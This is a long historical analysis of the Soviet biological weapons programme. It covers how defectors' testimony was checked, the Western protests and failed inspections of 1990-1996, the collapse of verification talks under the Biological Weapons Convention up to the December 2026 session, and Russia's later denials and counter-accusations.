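Sergei Popov knew the program's laboratory work from heading a division at Vector and later one at Obolensk, where he stayed until 1992. He then left for Britain and later moved to the United States. By the time he left, the Soviet Union had collapsed and funding for the laboratories was shrinking. That would have been reason enough for a scientist to look abroad, but it does not show what Popov's main reason was.

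Popov described two projects, code-named Bonfire and Factor, that aimed to give known microbes new properties. Leitenberg's slides list both. Managers could report the genetic research only in outline, so Popov's testimony gave outsiders a better idea of how far it had gone. His testimony concerns research, so it doesn't conflict with Leitenberg's finding that the stockpile contained no genetically modified agents.

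By the summer of 1992, Britain and the United States had another source. On 24 August the British foreign secretary, Douglas Hurd, and his American counterpart, Lawrence Eagleburger, wrote privately to the Russian foreign minister that parts of the program were continuing in secret, apparently without the knowledge of Yeltsin, who had banned it in April. The letter, which Urban obtained, mentioned work towards industrial production of an unusually resistant strain of plague. Pasechnik said that such experiments had not yet succeeded when he left in 1989, so the claim must have come from someone with newer information, and Alibek had not yet defected.

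Leitenberg's slides mention that another person defected from Pasechnik's old institute just before the talks that the two Western governments forced on Moscow that September. This defector is the most likely source, but neither the slides nor Urban's article gives a name, post or motive, so it's hard for outsiders to judge the charge. When a member of Parliament asked the British government to publish the letter, Foreign Office minister Douglas Hogg replied that the exchanges were confidential (Hansard, 1993).

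### How others checked the testimony

The witnesses agreed that Biopreparat was a civilian front for a weapons program. *Vladimir Pasechnik, 64, Germ Expert Who Defected* (Saxon, 2001) treats Alibek's defection as confirmation of what Pasechnik had said. The confirmation was good because the two men had held different posts, left three years apart and gone to different countries. But their accounts were not fully independent. Britain had shared Pasechnik's information with Washington very early, so Alibek's debriefers already had an account for him to match. Both men had also worked in Biopreparat, and they may have heard the same rumours about matters that the army kept to itself.

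Visits to the sites gave limited confirmation of the defectors' accounts. In January 1991 Davis and other British and American experts saw four Biopreparat institutes, including one in Leningrad. They found chambers built for explosive tests at Obolensk, and Vector had the kind of equipment needed to test viruses as weapons. This fitted what Pasechnik had said. But Davis conceded that scientists could always claim to be studying such viruses out of curiosity, and he relied on the context to rule that out. He also recalls that the place felt "ominous", though this is poor evidence because he had come looking for a weapons program. Stepnogorsk, which lay in independent Kazakhstan after 1991, was a better test. The Americans who got inside found production capacity that broadly supported Alibek's account.

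Some scientists who stayed in Russia also confirmed the story, though they had less reason than the defectors to please Western officials. Domaradskij confirmed it in his memoir. The current director of Ovchinnikov's old institute described the decrees and the institutes involved while boasting about his institute's "biosecurity" work, which makes his account more convincing.

Others still denied any involvement. When Urban visited Pasechnik's old institute in December 1992, its new director, Yevgeny Sventitsky, told him it had never been directly involved in making biological weapons. Pasechnik said that Sventitsky used to run the institute's explosive test chamber. A scientist there whispered to Urban not to believe the director. By then the Russian foreign ministry had told the United Nations that offensive research had gone on in Leningrad, Obolensk and Koltsovo, so Sventitsky was contradicting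 his own government.

The most useful check on the defectors' accounts came from the papers of Vitaly Katayev, a Central Committee official, now at the Hoover Institution in California. Alibek told Frontline that pressure on the program began in 1986 or 1987, when the government asked whether Biopreparat could open some sites without revealing their purpose. Katayev's papers, which became public years after that interview, record the same worry at a higher level. According to Leitenberg, they show that the Politburo was discussing biological weapons by November 1986 because it expected a chemical weapons treaty to bring foreign inspectors. The Politburo wanted the stockpiles and the lines for filling munitions gone within 18 months, but the army and Biopreparat kept winning extensions.

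Genuine Soviet documents were not always more truthful than the defectors. Zaikov's memorandum of May 1990 told Gorbachev about the program and said that the Americans were doing the same, but it also contained some disinformation. Hoffman concludes from it that Soviet officials lied to each other as well as to the world.

### Where Alibek is reliable

| Alibek's claim | Other evidence | Assessment |
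|---|---|---|
| Biopreparat hid a weapons program | Pasechnik, Domaradskij, the Russian declaration of 1992 | True |
| Officials were preparing for foreign visits by 1986 or 1987 | Katayev's papers | True |
| The army destroyed its stocks around the end of the 1980s | Leitenberg puts this between 1989 and 1991 | Roughly true |
| The army had made hundreds of tons of anthrax | The CIA and the Pentagon thought he overstated production | Amount uncertain |
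| Scientists were adding foreign genes to smallpox | Leitenberg lists a project of this kind on a related virus | Plausible as research |
| Officials decided in 1988 to put germs on the SS-18 missile | Leitenberg says that work began in the 1970s and stalled | No finished weapon |
| Soviet forces used tularaemia, a bacterial disease, at Stalingrad in 1942 | Leitenberg calls the allegation spurious | Probably false |

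The doubtful claims mostly concern things outside Alibek's job. He says that the institute at Kirov stored about 20 tons of plague and the one at Zagorsk about 20 tons of smallpox, but both institutes belonged to the Ministry of Defence, not Biopreparat. When the interviewer asked for a total, he said nobody had calculated it that way and offered "dozens or even hundreds of tons". His claim about Stalingrad concerns fighting that took place eight years before he was born.

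He did not always choose the most alarming number. He thought the Sverdlovsk accident released no more than 100 grams of anthrax, which is about a hundred times Meselson's highest estimate but only a hundredth of the 10 kilograms that the Defense Intelligence Agency had allowed for.

Alibek's account of the SS-18 in *Biohazard* claims less than most retellings do. General Lebedinsky, then commander of the 15th Directorate, told him that leaders had decided to arm the missile with germs. Three colonels from the General Staff wanted to know how long the preparation would take. Alibek made a quick estimate and never saw them again. All this could have happened without anyone building the weapon. Alibek also writes that Biopreparat paid little attention to deployment, and that he had never before met anyone from the colonels' unit. He writes that several American cities came up as targets at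 later meetings, but in the television interview he says only that "we can assume" such cities.

Davis seems to have been less sceptical than Leitenberg. When his interviewer assumed that the Soviet Union could put living organisms on intercontinental missiles, Davis called it "an incredible achievement". But he gave no evidence for it, and Leitenberg's objection that Alibek never mentioned the missile to his debriefers is still serious. In *Biohazard* Alibek answers Western sceptics only in general terms, saying he knows from his knowledge and experience that they are wrong.

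Russian officials dismissed the talk of modified smallpox strains, asking why anyone would alter a virus that was already so terrible. Alibek compared altering it to building a 100-megaton bomb when both superpowers already had very large ones, and said weapons makers always want the next step. Davis also found the idea of modified strains believable, though he put it "right at the edge" of what the program was attempting.

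None of the witnesses could say much about war plans, which were above their clearance. Zilinskas and Leitenberg asked former weapons scientists how the army meant to use the weapons. The scientists could list five types of war that the General Staff had in mind, from an all-out nuclear exchange to a local conflict, but they could only make educated guesses, based on talking with military colleagues, about where biological weapons fitted in. Pasechnik believed that many high officials must have known the program's purpose, but this was also a guess, and Leitenberg's evidence suggests that very few knew all of it.

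### Why one insider mattered so much

The Convention had been in force for nearly fifteen years when Pasechnik defected. Western governments already strongly suspected, from satellites, intercepts and émigrés, that the Soviet Union was violating it. Photographs could not show what a laboratory was for, but Pasechnik had read this in his own files, and within months he confirmed their suspicion.

The comparison slightly understates what the technical methods could do, because governments had not used them as fully as they could have. Davis complained of "going to sleep" after signing a piece of paper. The debriefers could also check Pasechnik's account against the earlier intelligence. But people had supplied the crucial leads before. Zilinskas writes that the German officer who pointed the Americans to Vozrozhdeniya Island had got his information from Soviet prisoners of war, and that some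 of what such prisoners said was wrong.

An insider's knowledge also goes out of date. By 1992 Pasechnik could still explain how Biopreparat had worked, but he could not tell the British and Americans whether it was obeying Yeltsin. They needed to hear that from someone who had left more recently.

### Why so few came forward

Only a handful of the program's tens of thousands of staff are known to have taken its secrets abroad. Most of the others lacked F clearance, so they had little to reveal beyond their suspicions.

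Even people who knew about the weapons might not have known they were illegal. Pasechnik, like other Biopreparat scientists, said he had not known of the treaty, although he had run an institute for more than a decade. Davis thought some of the scientists he met in 1991 had probably never heard of it. Alibek did know about the treaty, but for years he believed the Americans were cheating too. Alibek, who had trained as a doctor, writes that for a long time he saw no contradiction between his medical oath and preparing for mass murder.

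Pasechnik recalled colleagues saying they had well-paid jobs and no reason to change anything. He reportedly began planning his escape in 1988 but had to wait until the next year for permission to travel. One of his sons said that even in England, Pasechnik always expected the KGB to come for him.

The timing suggests that opportunity mattered at least as much as conscience. Smithson recorded private objections, but Alibek, Popov and probably the fourth source left only in 1992, after the Soviet Union, which had guarded them, had collapsed.

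Outsiders learned almost nothing about the military side, because the known defectors all came from Biopreparat. Leitenberg still lists what the army's three institutes have done since 1992 among the unanswered questions.

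## Confrontation, denial and failed inspections, 1990-1996

Soviet officials began preparing for questions within weeks of Pasechnik's defection, before London or Washington had confronted them with what he knew. Some of this preparation is recorded in the papers of Katayev, a former missile designer who joined the Central Committee's defence industry department in 1974. The collection fills 20 boxes and reached the Hoover Institution in 2002, the year after his death, according to Porfirenko's *Register of the Vitalii Leonidovich Kataev papers* (2007). Wilson Center's *Book Discussion*, a summary of a talk by Hoffman, says Katayev had a "front row seat" at Soviet discussions of the arms race.

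These officials also misled one another, so their memos are better evidence of what people in Moscow told each other than of what the laboratories did.

### The argument over Sverdlovsk

On 19 December 1989, ten years after the Sverdlovsk outbreak, an official drafted a note for his colleagues on what had caused it, because people at home and abroad kept asking. According to Hoffman's summary of the note, senior officials had discussed how to respond and had decided to keep saying that the anthrax had natural causes. The official repeated this cover story but hinted that the military compound might have been involved.

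The Foreign Ministry then tried to be slightly more open. On 5 January 1990 it sent 15 people a draft resolution for the Central Committee. The draft would have had Moscow tell the West that it was investigating Sverdlovsk, and offer to exchange some information with the Americans about biological weapons. Dmitri Yazov, the defence minister, objected on 10 January. He wrote that there had been no accident at the compound, and that an exchange would contradict all the Soviet claims that the country had never had such weapons.

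Viktor Karpov, a deputy foreign minister, backed down the next day. He blamed "unfortunate ambiguous wording", and the passage was removed from the draft. Two Central Committee staff members still complained that he should never have circulated it and had "no right to disclose" information about biological weapons. One of them was Katayev, whose archive later exposed the affair.

Some Soviet diplomats may have believed what they told foreigners, but Karpov probably did not. When Alibek later brought him the official reply to a Western protest, Karpov reportedly said he knew none of it was true.

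### The protest of 14 May 1990

The British and American ambassadors in Moscow, Rodric Braithwaite and Jack Matlock, delivered a joint protest on 14 May 1990. They told Alexander Bessmertnykh, the first deputy foreign minister, that their governments had information about a large, secret Soviet biological weapons program. Leitenberg told Congress that this happened in mid-March, but the May date is almost certainly right. Bessmertnykh's notes of the meeting are among Katayev's papers, and Zaikov wrote to Gorbachev about the program on 15 May. Leitenberg himself dates the start of the Western approaches to Soviet leaders to May 1990.

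Gorbachev had asked for Zaikov's letter, the memorandum that mixed admissions with disinformation, and it also went to Eduard Shevardnadze, the foreign minister. On the same day Zaikov, Shevardnadze, Yazov and the head of the KGB signed a note about the coming talks with James Baker, the US secretary of state. The resulting instructions, National Security Archive's *On the directives for negotiations with the US Secretary of State* (1990), called these talks the last important stage of preparation for a summit in Washington. The protest had therefore reached Moscow when Soviet leaders particularly wanted to avoid a quarrel.

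On 17 May Shevardnadze took Baker sightseeing in Zagorsk, a town with a famous monastery that was also home to the army's virus institute. They travelled in Shevardnadze's limousine with two interpreters and no aides, and on the way Baker gave Shevardnadze a short paper on what the Americans knew. As Baker remembered it, Shevardnadze replied that "he didn't think it could be so, but he would check it out." Zaikov had written to Shevardnadze about the program two days earlier.

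Bush raised the subject privately with Gorbachev at Camp David on 2 June, and Thatcher raised it in Moscow about a week later. Leitenberg counts as many as 15 occasions up to July 1991 when Western leaders, ministers or senior officials pressed Gorbachev or Shevardnadze to close the program. Thatcher's successor, John Major, wrote to Gorbachev on 5 April 1991 and enclosed a paper on the Soviet program, which Porfirenko lists among Katayev's files. These approaches led to visits to some of the sites but did not end the program.

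### What Shevardnadze told Baker

Baker gave Shevardnadze another paper in Paris in July 1990. Officials met in Zaikov's office on 27 July and again on 30 July to write the answer Shevardnadze would give at Irkutsk on 1 August. The Meselson Archive has both a draft, *Comrade Shevardnadze's response to J. Baker's memo* (1990), and his actual talking points, *Biological weapons*.

Both the draft and the final version contain the sentence "We have no biological weapons." Both also assure the Americans that no current activity breaches the Convention, but neither mentions past activity. According to the draft, the leadership had looked into Soviet compliance and was considering a law to make violations a crime. The drafters later added that it had also taken "special decisions" and instructed the authorities to comply rigorously. This addition might have made a careful listener suspicious, since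 a country with no program would seem not to need special decisions. The Politburo had been discussing the destruction of the stockpiles since 1986, so the addition was closer to the truth than the claim to have no biological weapons.

Shevardnadze also offered to let American specialists visit and work at any site named in Baker's paper, starting that year. The final version added joint research on defence against biological weapons. But the Americans could name only the sites they already knew about, largely thanks to Pasechnik. Soviet officials had known for nine months that he was gone.

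Shevardnadze later came close to admitting what he had done. He wrote in his memoirs that Baker might have doubted his honesty over "an unpleasant story I do not intend to tell here", and added that "Lying is always unproductive."

### Why London and Washington kept it private

When Bush met Gorbachev at Malta in December 1989, three weeks after the Berlin Wall fell, he did not bring up what Pasechnik had told the British, although they were already sharing it. *Washington Camp David Summit 30 Years Ago* (National Security Archive, 2020) shows that the main subjects at the summit that followed the protest were German unification, the Soviet economic crisis and the Baltic republics' bids for independence, which Gorbachev was resisting. The two governments were also negotiating cuts in long-range nuclear weapons and in the armies facing each other across Europe. All of this depended on Gorbachev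 cooperating and staying in power.

The catalogue entry for the record of Thatcher's talk with Gorbachev gives an idea of how biological weapons ranked. Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *Soviet Union* (2016) lists them eighth of 15 subjects, after Germany, NATO and Lithuania but before the British embassy residence and a royal visit. The Foreign Office had prepared her for the subject, though, with a separate two-page brief, also in the catalogue, that included advice on what to say.

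There was a reasonable case for protesting privately. The public accusation over Sverdlovsk in 1980 had brought only a flat denial, and a private protest gave Gorbachev a chance to close the program without publicly humiliating his army. Leitenberg also describes these months as Gorbachev's weakest in office, with food shortages in the cities, republics demanding independence, and Yeltsin beginning to seek power. A public scandal might have helped the hardliners, who would have been even less likely to end the program.

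The disadvantage was that Soviet leaders faced almost no consequences for lying. Each time Gorbachev or Shevardnadze denied the program, Western leaders could only ask again, because any real penalty would have put at risk something they wanted more. The other parties to the Convention might have applied pressure of their own, but they had no part in these exchanges. It is hard to say whether publicity would have worked better. It had achieved little in the 1980s, but the accusers did not yet have testimony from an insider like Pasechnik.

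### What Gorbachev knew

Leitenberg writes that Politburo documents show "with absolute certainty" that Gorbachev knew of the illegal program while denying it to Bush, Thatcher and Baker. Hoffman, writing more cautiously for the National Security Archive, says that Gorbachev's role before 15 May 1990 is "not clear", and that Zaikov's letter shows Gorbachev learned some details on that date.

The two accounts disagree less than it seems, because the denials Leitenberg has in mind came after the letter. Zaikov had told Gorbachev about the program 18 days before Camp David, so on either account Gorbachev was lying by then. Urban reported that some Russian Foreign Ministry officials also said he was lying, although British diplomats were too polite to say it.

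It is harder to establish what Gorbachev knew about the program before 1990. He led the Politburo when it discussed the subject in November 1986, and it is difficult to believe that he missed the discussion. By Smithson's account, he also approved the program's five-year plan in 1987. But if he already knew the program well, it is odd that he needed a written account from Zaikov right after the ambassadors' visit. He may have wanted something on paper to share with Shevardnadze, or he may not have known the details. According to Leitenberg, military officials habitually lied to Gorbachev and the rest of the Politburo. Most likely he had known for years that the program existed but never had an accurate description of it.

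It is also puzzling that Gorbachev did not stop the program, since he overrode the Defence Ministry to cut missiles, tanks and aircraft. Hoffman argues that Gorbachev's achievements in ending the Cold War grew out of his wish for radical change at home. If so, he had little to gain from closing the biological weapons program. It was cheap compared with missiles and armies, so closing it would have freed little money, and he could not take credit abroad for giving up something he said he did not have. Leitenberg thinks Gorbachev simply had too many other crises by 1990 and too little authority over his generals.

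### The visits of 1991

David Kelly, a British government microbiologist, went on all the visits that the three countries made to one another's sites. He described them in the *Verification Yearbook 2002*, published by VERTIC, a London group that studies how to check compliance with treaties.

| Date | Visitors | Sites |
|---|---|---|
| January 1991 | American and British | Chekhov, Obolensk, Koltsovo, Leningrad |
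| December 1991 | Soviet | Dugway, Fort Detrick, Pine Bluff, Swiftwater (United States) |
| October 1993 | American and British | Pokrov, Berdsk |
| January 1994 | American and British | Omutninsk, Obolensk |
| February 1994 | Russian | Vigo, Groton, Plum Island (United States) |
| March 1994 | Russian | Liverpool (Britain) |

Gorbachev invited the British and Americans in 1990, apparently without conditions. By the time officials met late that year to arrange the details, the Soviet side expected to make visits in return. The negotiators had to agree on the length of each visit, the size of the team, vaccinations, recording, and which buildings belonged to a site. They also agreed in advance on which institutes the team would see. This gave the institutes time to clean up and prepare cover stories.

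The British and Americans picked four Biopreparat institutes to visit, all of which Pasechnik had known well. At Obolensk, officials kept them out of the plague laboratories and some of the test chambers, citing quarantine rules that Kelly thought spurious. At Koltsovo, technical staff said they were researching smallpox, but senior officials then contradicted them. The admission was serious because Koltsovo was not one of the two laboratories allowed to keep the virus. At Pasechnik's old institute in Leningrad, officials said that the test chambers were agricultural equipment and that some enclosed milling machines were for grinding salt.

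The visitors could compare these stories with Pasechnik's account, and Kelly was satisfied that Pasechnik had described the sites accurately. But the team had no access to documents and argued with its hosts over taking samples. Kelly judged that neither these visits nor the later ones produced a "smoking gun".

In December 1991, in the last weeks of the Soviet Union, a Soviet team toured four American sites it had chosen. Three had belonged to the weapons program that Nixon closed. The visitors saw dilapidated storage bunkers, derelict lines for filling weapons, partly dismantled test chambers, and test grids at Dugway that still worked. They claimed the United States had mothballed its program and could revive it. Kelly saw this as an obvious attempt to match the Western accusations.

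The Soviet delegation could cite the working grids as evidence of an American biological weapons program, though the US Army had been using them for defensive work connected with the Gulf War. Most of the rest was in ruins, and the tour convinced Alibek that there was no American program.

### Yeltsin's admission and decree

Yeltsin had been the Communist Party's chief in the Sverdlovsk region when anthrax broke out there in 1979, so he already knew something about the subject. The Meselson Archive's *Sverdlovsk Chronology* also lists papers on the outbreak that Yeltsin received in 1991 from his adviser Alexei Yablokov, a biologist. As leader of an independent Russia, Yeltsin had less reason than Gorbachev to protect the old lie, because other people had told it. Leitenberg nonetheless says the Americans forced him to make the public admission.

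In April 1992 Yeltsin banned offensive work by decree. *Izvestiya* ran the headline "This Means Work Was Under Way And We Were Deceived", as catalogued in CBW Events' *USSR and the Biological Weapons Convention*. A few months later, Russia declared to the United Nations that all offensive work had ended on the day of the decree, which would have been remarkably quick for a program with tens of thousands of staff.

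Yeltsin had promised Bush and Major that he would dismiss the officials who had run the program, but he never did. According to Leitenberg, the same men had advised him in January 1992 to continue it. He appointed a commission under General Anatoly Kuntsevich to oversee the disarmament, and later promised to dismiss Kuntsevich too.

Leitenberg calls Yeltsin "inept and disinterested" and says Yeltsin thought he could abolish the program by decree. In their letter of August 1992, Hurd and Eagleburger took the kinder view that he did not know what was still going on. Grigory Berdennikov, the deputy foreign minister, gave this view some support when he admitted to Urban that his ministry did not really know what Biopreparat was doing: "When we speak to those people they say 'no'. So what can we do?" But ignorance does not explain why Yeltsin left those people in their jobs, since he could have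 replaced them without knowing exactly what each laboratory was doing.

### The Trilateral Statement

The letter led to a meeting in Moscow on 10 and 11 September 1992, and on 14 September the three governments issued a joint statement, usually called the Trilateral Statement. Russia declared in it that it had ended offensive research, dismantled production lines, closed test facilities and dissolved the Defence Ministry department that had run the program. It agreed to accept visits to any non-military biological site at any time, provided that visitors respected commercial secrets. The three governments also planned working groups on subjects including exchanging accounts of their past programs and converting weapons plants to civilian use.

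Leitenberg says that the statement committed Russia to opening its military laboratories. In Kelly's summary for VERTIC, the commitment to accept visits "at any time" covers only non-military sites. Kelly also writes that the talks soon focused on procedures for visiting military sites. The two accounts could both be correct if Russia accepted military visits in principle and left the terms to be negotiated later.

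Russia's own inquiry was a poor start. In November 1992 a commission of senior academics spent four days investigating Pasechnik's old institute, with British and American observers present. The observers ended up asking the questions while the Russians watched. The commission found nothing improper in the institute's current work, and the observers left deeply frustrated.

### How the visits broke down

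The teams that visited Russia in October 1993 and January 1994 found evidence of biological weapons activity after the Convention took effect in 1975. At Pokrov, Berdsk and Omutninsk, they saw large production lines in hardened buildings, test chambers, space for weapons-filling lines, and safety precautions far beyond what the current work required.

But the agreement allowed only four sites in each round, which led to disputes over what counted as one site. Berdsk and Omutninsk shared their grounds with other organisations the visitors wanted to see. The Russians treated each legal entity as a separate site, so a team could look next door only by giving up a visit elsewhere. A May 1993 agreement on commercial secrets had already limited recording and sampling. The visitors were supposed to give a day's notice, but they often gave it on a Friday for the following Monday, and Kelly thought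 the Russian sites were clearly prepared.

When the Russians' turn came, they asked to see two sites owned by the drug company Pfizer, one of which, at Vigo in Indiana, had been a germ weapons plant in the Second World War. Pfizer feared for its commercial secrets and let them in only after Vice-President Al Gore intervened. They found equipment that plainly dated from the 1940s. In Liverpool they visited Evans Medical, which they suspected of making anthrax. The company had packaged anthrax vaccine for British troops in the Gulf War, and Kelly says it dealt with the visit comfortably.

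Kelly thought accepting such return visits was the first step in eroding British and American confidence. The Western governments were investigating a suspected violation, and he saw no reason for Russia to inspect them in return. Reciprocity let Russia turn attention towards the West and make counter-accusations. But he conceded that it kept the process going and may have helped Moscow persuade its institute directors to let foreigners in.

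The talks after the visits went badly. In London in April 1994, the British and Americans gave a confidential account of their former weapons programs, and the Russians gave none in return. Russia also wanted "Rules of the Road" that would limit each future visit to two days, exclude parts of a location, and require both sides to agree beforehand on the visit's purpose. The last rule would have let the hosts refuse the questions they most wanted to avoid. Russian officials did present an account of their offensive work in Moscow that October, but it fell well short of what the British and Americans expected.

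The list of disputes then grew. The Russians wanted access to American military medical laboratories overseas, and other sites of interest lay in former Soviet republics that were not parties to the talks. In October 1995 the negotiators added sites that had been active before 1975, which the Convention had never covered. They did not meet again. In April 1996 the Russian foreign minister, Yevgeny Primakov, wrote to the American secretary of state, Warren Christopher, who did not reply.

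Leitenberg blames Russian negotiators for the collapse of the talks. Kelly agrees that Russia's refusal to account for its program or open its military sites did much to cause the failure, but he also blames a lack of "collective resolve". The unanswered letter supports Kelly on this point. By the mid-1990s, Washington had other business with Moscow that looked more likely to succeed, much as it had in 1990. Clinton and his officials appealed to Yeltsin repeatedly, but they were not willing to let the whole relationship depend on his answer.

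### What aid opened and what stayed closed

Western aid helped foreigners gain access to places where inspectors had struggled. Biopreparat's institutes lost much of their state funding after the Soviet collapse, so their managers needed customers and grants. The International Science and Technology Center in Moscow offered weapons scientists paid civilian research, and the American Cooperative Threat Reduction program funded work to dismantle old weapons facilities. The European Union also gave aid. Leitenberg credits this help with giving foreigners access to the Biopreparat and Ministry of Agriculture sites and assuring them that the sites had turned to legitimate research and commerce. He also thinks that almost none of the program's expertise or materials reached other countries.

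Kelly was less impressed in 2002. He wrote that the aid projects had rarely revealed anything about the past program or given convincing proof that Russia was now complying. Many of the senior directors who had worked on weapons were still in charge. He added that some institutes had converted because they needed the income, not because of arms control. Their motive matters more for judging whether a laboratory might return to weapons work than for judging what it does now. A foreign scientist who works in a laboratory for months will learn far more about its current work than an inspector on a two-day visit, but has no particular reason to see its old files.

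The three governments had put conversion on their list in September 1992 but then neglected it while they argued about visits. Kelly counted it among the parts of the agreement that would have benefited Russia. If the governments had pursued it alongside the inspections, Russian negotiators would at least have had something to lose by stalling.

Aid also reached some former military sites outside Russia. SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that tracks armaments, records that in October 2001 the United States agreed to give Uzbekistan up to $6 million, partly to destroy any pathogens left on Vozrozhdeniye Island, the old test range. The army's institutes at Kirov, Zagorsk and Sverdlovsk were in Russia and still belonged to the Defence Ministry, so they had less need of foreign grants. No British or American inspection team ever entered them, although a Soviet team had toured Fort Detrick and Dugway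 in 1991. All three were still closed to outsiders when Leitenberg testified in 2014.

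## What the breach did to the ban and to the taboo

No government left the Convention when Yeltsin admitted that the Soviet Union had broken it. The parties had already begun trying to add a way to check on one another, which the negotiators of 1971 had left out. In September 1991 they asked a group of experts whether verification was technically possible. In 1994, with the Russian admission on record and United Nations inspectors at work in Iraq, they set up the Ad Hoc Group to negotiate a legally binding protocol.

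### The protocol that failed in 2001

By the spring of 2001 the group's Hungarian chairman, Tibor Tóth, had a complete draft. Each year, every party would declare its biological defence program, its highest-security laboratories and certain large production plants. A new international organisation would send small teams to declared sites, some picked at random, to see whether the declarations made sense. A party that suspected a breach could also ask the organisation's executive council to approve an investigation of a particular site.

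On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the group that his government could not support the draft and that rewording it would not help. The United States thought the inspections were too weak to catch a determined cheat, yet intrusive enough to expose American defence work and drug companies' secrets. The group worked by consensus, so one refusal was enough to block the draft. According to CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections, and on to the Meeting* (2025), some delegates wanted to carry on without the Americans, which a different voting rule would have allowed. That December, on the last day of a review conference, the United States proposed ending the group's mandate, and the conference adjourned for a year.

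Russia had also made the talks harder by pressing for lists of agents and threshold quantities, which many other delegates feared would weaken Article I's open-ended ban. With a threshold, a cheating government would also have known how much it could safely keep.

It is hard to say whether the protocol would have exposed something like Biopreparat. The experts who visited four of its institutes in 1991 had a defector's description of the sites and still found no conclusive proof, so a team sent to a site at random would probably have taken it for a vaccine factory. However, Soviet officials would have had to either hide plants like the one at Stepnogorsk completely or declare them and explain their size to foreigners entitled to ask. The Americans were right that the draft could not verify compliance, but it would have made cheating somewhat harder, which the Convention alone hardly did.

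### The working group and its last five days

The parties did not return to verification until 2022, when a review conference created a new working group. Its mandate includes "possible legally binding measures" (Littlewood and Lentzos, *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention*, 2024). The group covers seven topics, from scientific developments to compliance, and again every party must agree.

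The group came close to a partial result in December 2024. Delegates had nearly settled on two new bodies, one to follow advances in science and one to help countries with peaceful biology. On the second-to-last evening, Russia argued that neither could start until the group had finished every topic on its list. The next morning the Brazilian chairman, Frederico Meyer, gave a speech that Richard Guthrie, a veteran observer, called the most furious he had seen in international diplomacy. Meyer said he had thought "the devil was confined to the details", but that it had got into the room. CBW Events' *Fifth Session closure* (2024), which prints the speech in full, records that the session closed without adopting even a procedural report. Since 2022, Russia has also blocked substantive discussion at the Convention's annual meetings by objecting to the rules on observers.

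A year later the group ran out of time on page 21 of a 29-page draft. It made modest progress in February 2026, according to CBW Events' *The closure of the Eighth Session and some reflections* (2026), and rather more in August. By the end of the August session delegates had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5 per cent of the text, but each paragraph remains provisional until the parties adopt the whole report. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) names export controls as one of the hardest remaining disputes. Some governments want easier access to materials and technology for peaceful work, while others want to keep the right to refuse a sale.

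The tenth and last session opened on 7 December 2026, with five working days to finish. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, urged the delegates to agree that week so that the report could go to the next review conference in 2027, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat*. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, had warned in August, on his last working day in Geneva, that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding". CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) reports that some delegates were already wondering whether to take the subject elsewhere, perhaps to the Geneva Protocol of 1925.

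Even if delegates adopt the draft, its main step on verification would be to set up another working group. In August they were still arguing about what this group could discuss and whether any arrangements it considered could be binding, and the United States had raised questions about that last phrase, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). The United States has also said it wants to use artificial intelligence to monitor compliance. Giordano (2025), in *Biotechnologies and the Treaty Gap*, thinks this is promising but warns that the same algorithms could help violators evade both the treaty and the monitoring. The Convention will still have no inspectors at its next review conference, whatever delegates agree in Geneva.

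The Soviet breach is only partly to blame for this. It gave governments their best reason to want inspections, though opponents could later cite the failed visits to Russia as their best argument that inspections don't work. But the American agencies had already decided against on-site verification in 1971, before they knew of any breach.

### Russia takes back its admission

Russia took back Yeltsin's admission when Vladimir Putin came to power in 1999, according to *Life-science research and biosecurity concerns in the Russian Federation*. In *Biosecurity, Biological Weapons Nonproliferation, and Their Future*, a speech he gave as US assistant secretary of state, Ford (2019) said that Putin had gone back to denying that the program ever existed. He also said that Russia had never properly declared the program's end. If a government says it had no program, nobody can ask it which plants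 it closed or where the stocks went.

For over forty years, the United States has accused Moscow of some breach of the ban. In its first compliance report, in 1984, the government said that the Soviet Union maintained an offensive program, according to New Paradigms Forum's *Russian Arms Control Compliance*. In August 2020 the Commerce Department put three Russian institutes on a trade blacklist for their links to "the Russian biological weapons program", and Ford said afterwards that this was the first public statement that such a program exists today. The State Department has since made the same charge in its annual reports. It has also found China and North Korea in breach, as Arms Control Association's *U.S. Cites Arms Control Compliance Concerns* notes. In April 2025 the department said that nobody had ever verified the dismantling of a Chinese program that ran from the early 1950s to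 at least the late 1980s, according to The Washington Times (2025).

The 2020 charge against Russia had no independent confirmation from open sources, according to *Life-science research and biosecurity concerns in the Russian Federation*, but some facts are suggestive. In March 2012 the defence minister, Anatoly Serdyukov, spoke of a government plan to develop weapons based on new principles, including "genetic" ones. A genetic weapon would breach the Convention, though Serdyukov was listing futuristic weapons and may not have had a real project in mind. Zilinskas and Philippe Mauger also noticed that one Russian institute suddenly published far fewer papers, which could mean that its work had become secret. In October 2024 *The Washington Post* published satellite photographs of large new buildings at the army's virus institute at Zagorsk. Like the photographs of Vozrozhdeniya Island in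 1957, they cannot show what the buildings are for.

American officials sometimes weaken their own case. Ford told his audience that the Sverdlovsk leak killed more than 100 people "that we know of", but Meselson's team had documented 66 deaths. American intelligence was right about Sverdlovsk but wrong about yellow rain and about Iraq in 2003, so an American accusation alone should not settle the matter. A Ukrainian delegation made a worse claim in 2018, when it told NATO parliamentarians that Russia was reviving work on a combined virus that the journal article considers technically almost impossible.

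The same article shows that Russian biology lags well behind American and Chinese biology by most measures. This is less reassuring than it looks, because Soviet biology was also backward in 1971, and Ovchinnikov used that to argue for a weapons program. On the public evidence, a current Russian program is quite plausible but unproven. Western governments were in roughly the same position on the Soviet program before Pasechnik defected.

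### Moscow as the accuser

Since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Russia has accused the United States of running a military biological program in Ukrainian laboratories. It took this accusation further than any Western government had taken its own against Moscow. It called a formal consultative meeting under Article V, and in October 2022 it complained to the Security Council under Article VI, which no party had ever done. On 2 November, Russia and China voted for an investigation, the United States, Britain and France voted against, and ten members abstained. A resolution needs nine votes, so this one would have failed even without a veto.

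The laboratories exist, and the United States did pay for work at them. The money came through the Cooperative Threat Reduction program, which also helped dismantle Soviet weapons plants. The Pentagon said in 2022 that it had supported 46 Ukrainian laboratories and health sites. The stated purposes were to secure dangerous samples and detect outbreaks. Those purposes are much easier to believe for someone who knows that the Soviet Union had a huge biological weapons program and left its remains in several republics. Moscow now says the program never existed, which makes the American interest in these laboratories look stranger than it was.

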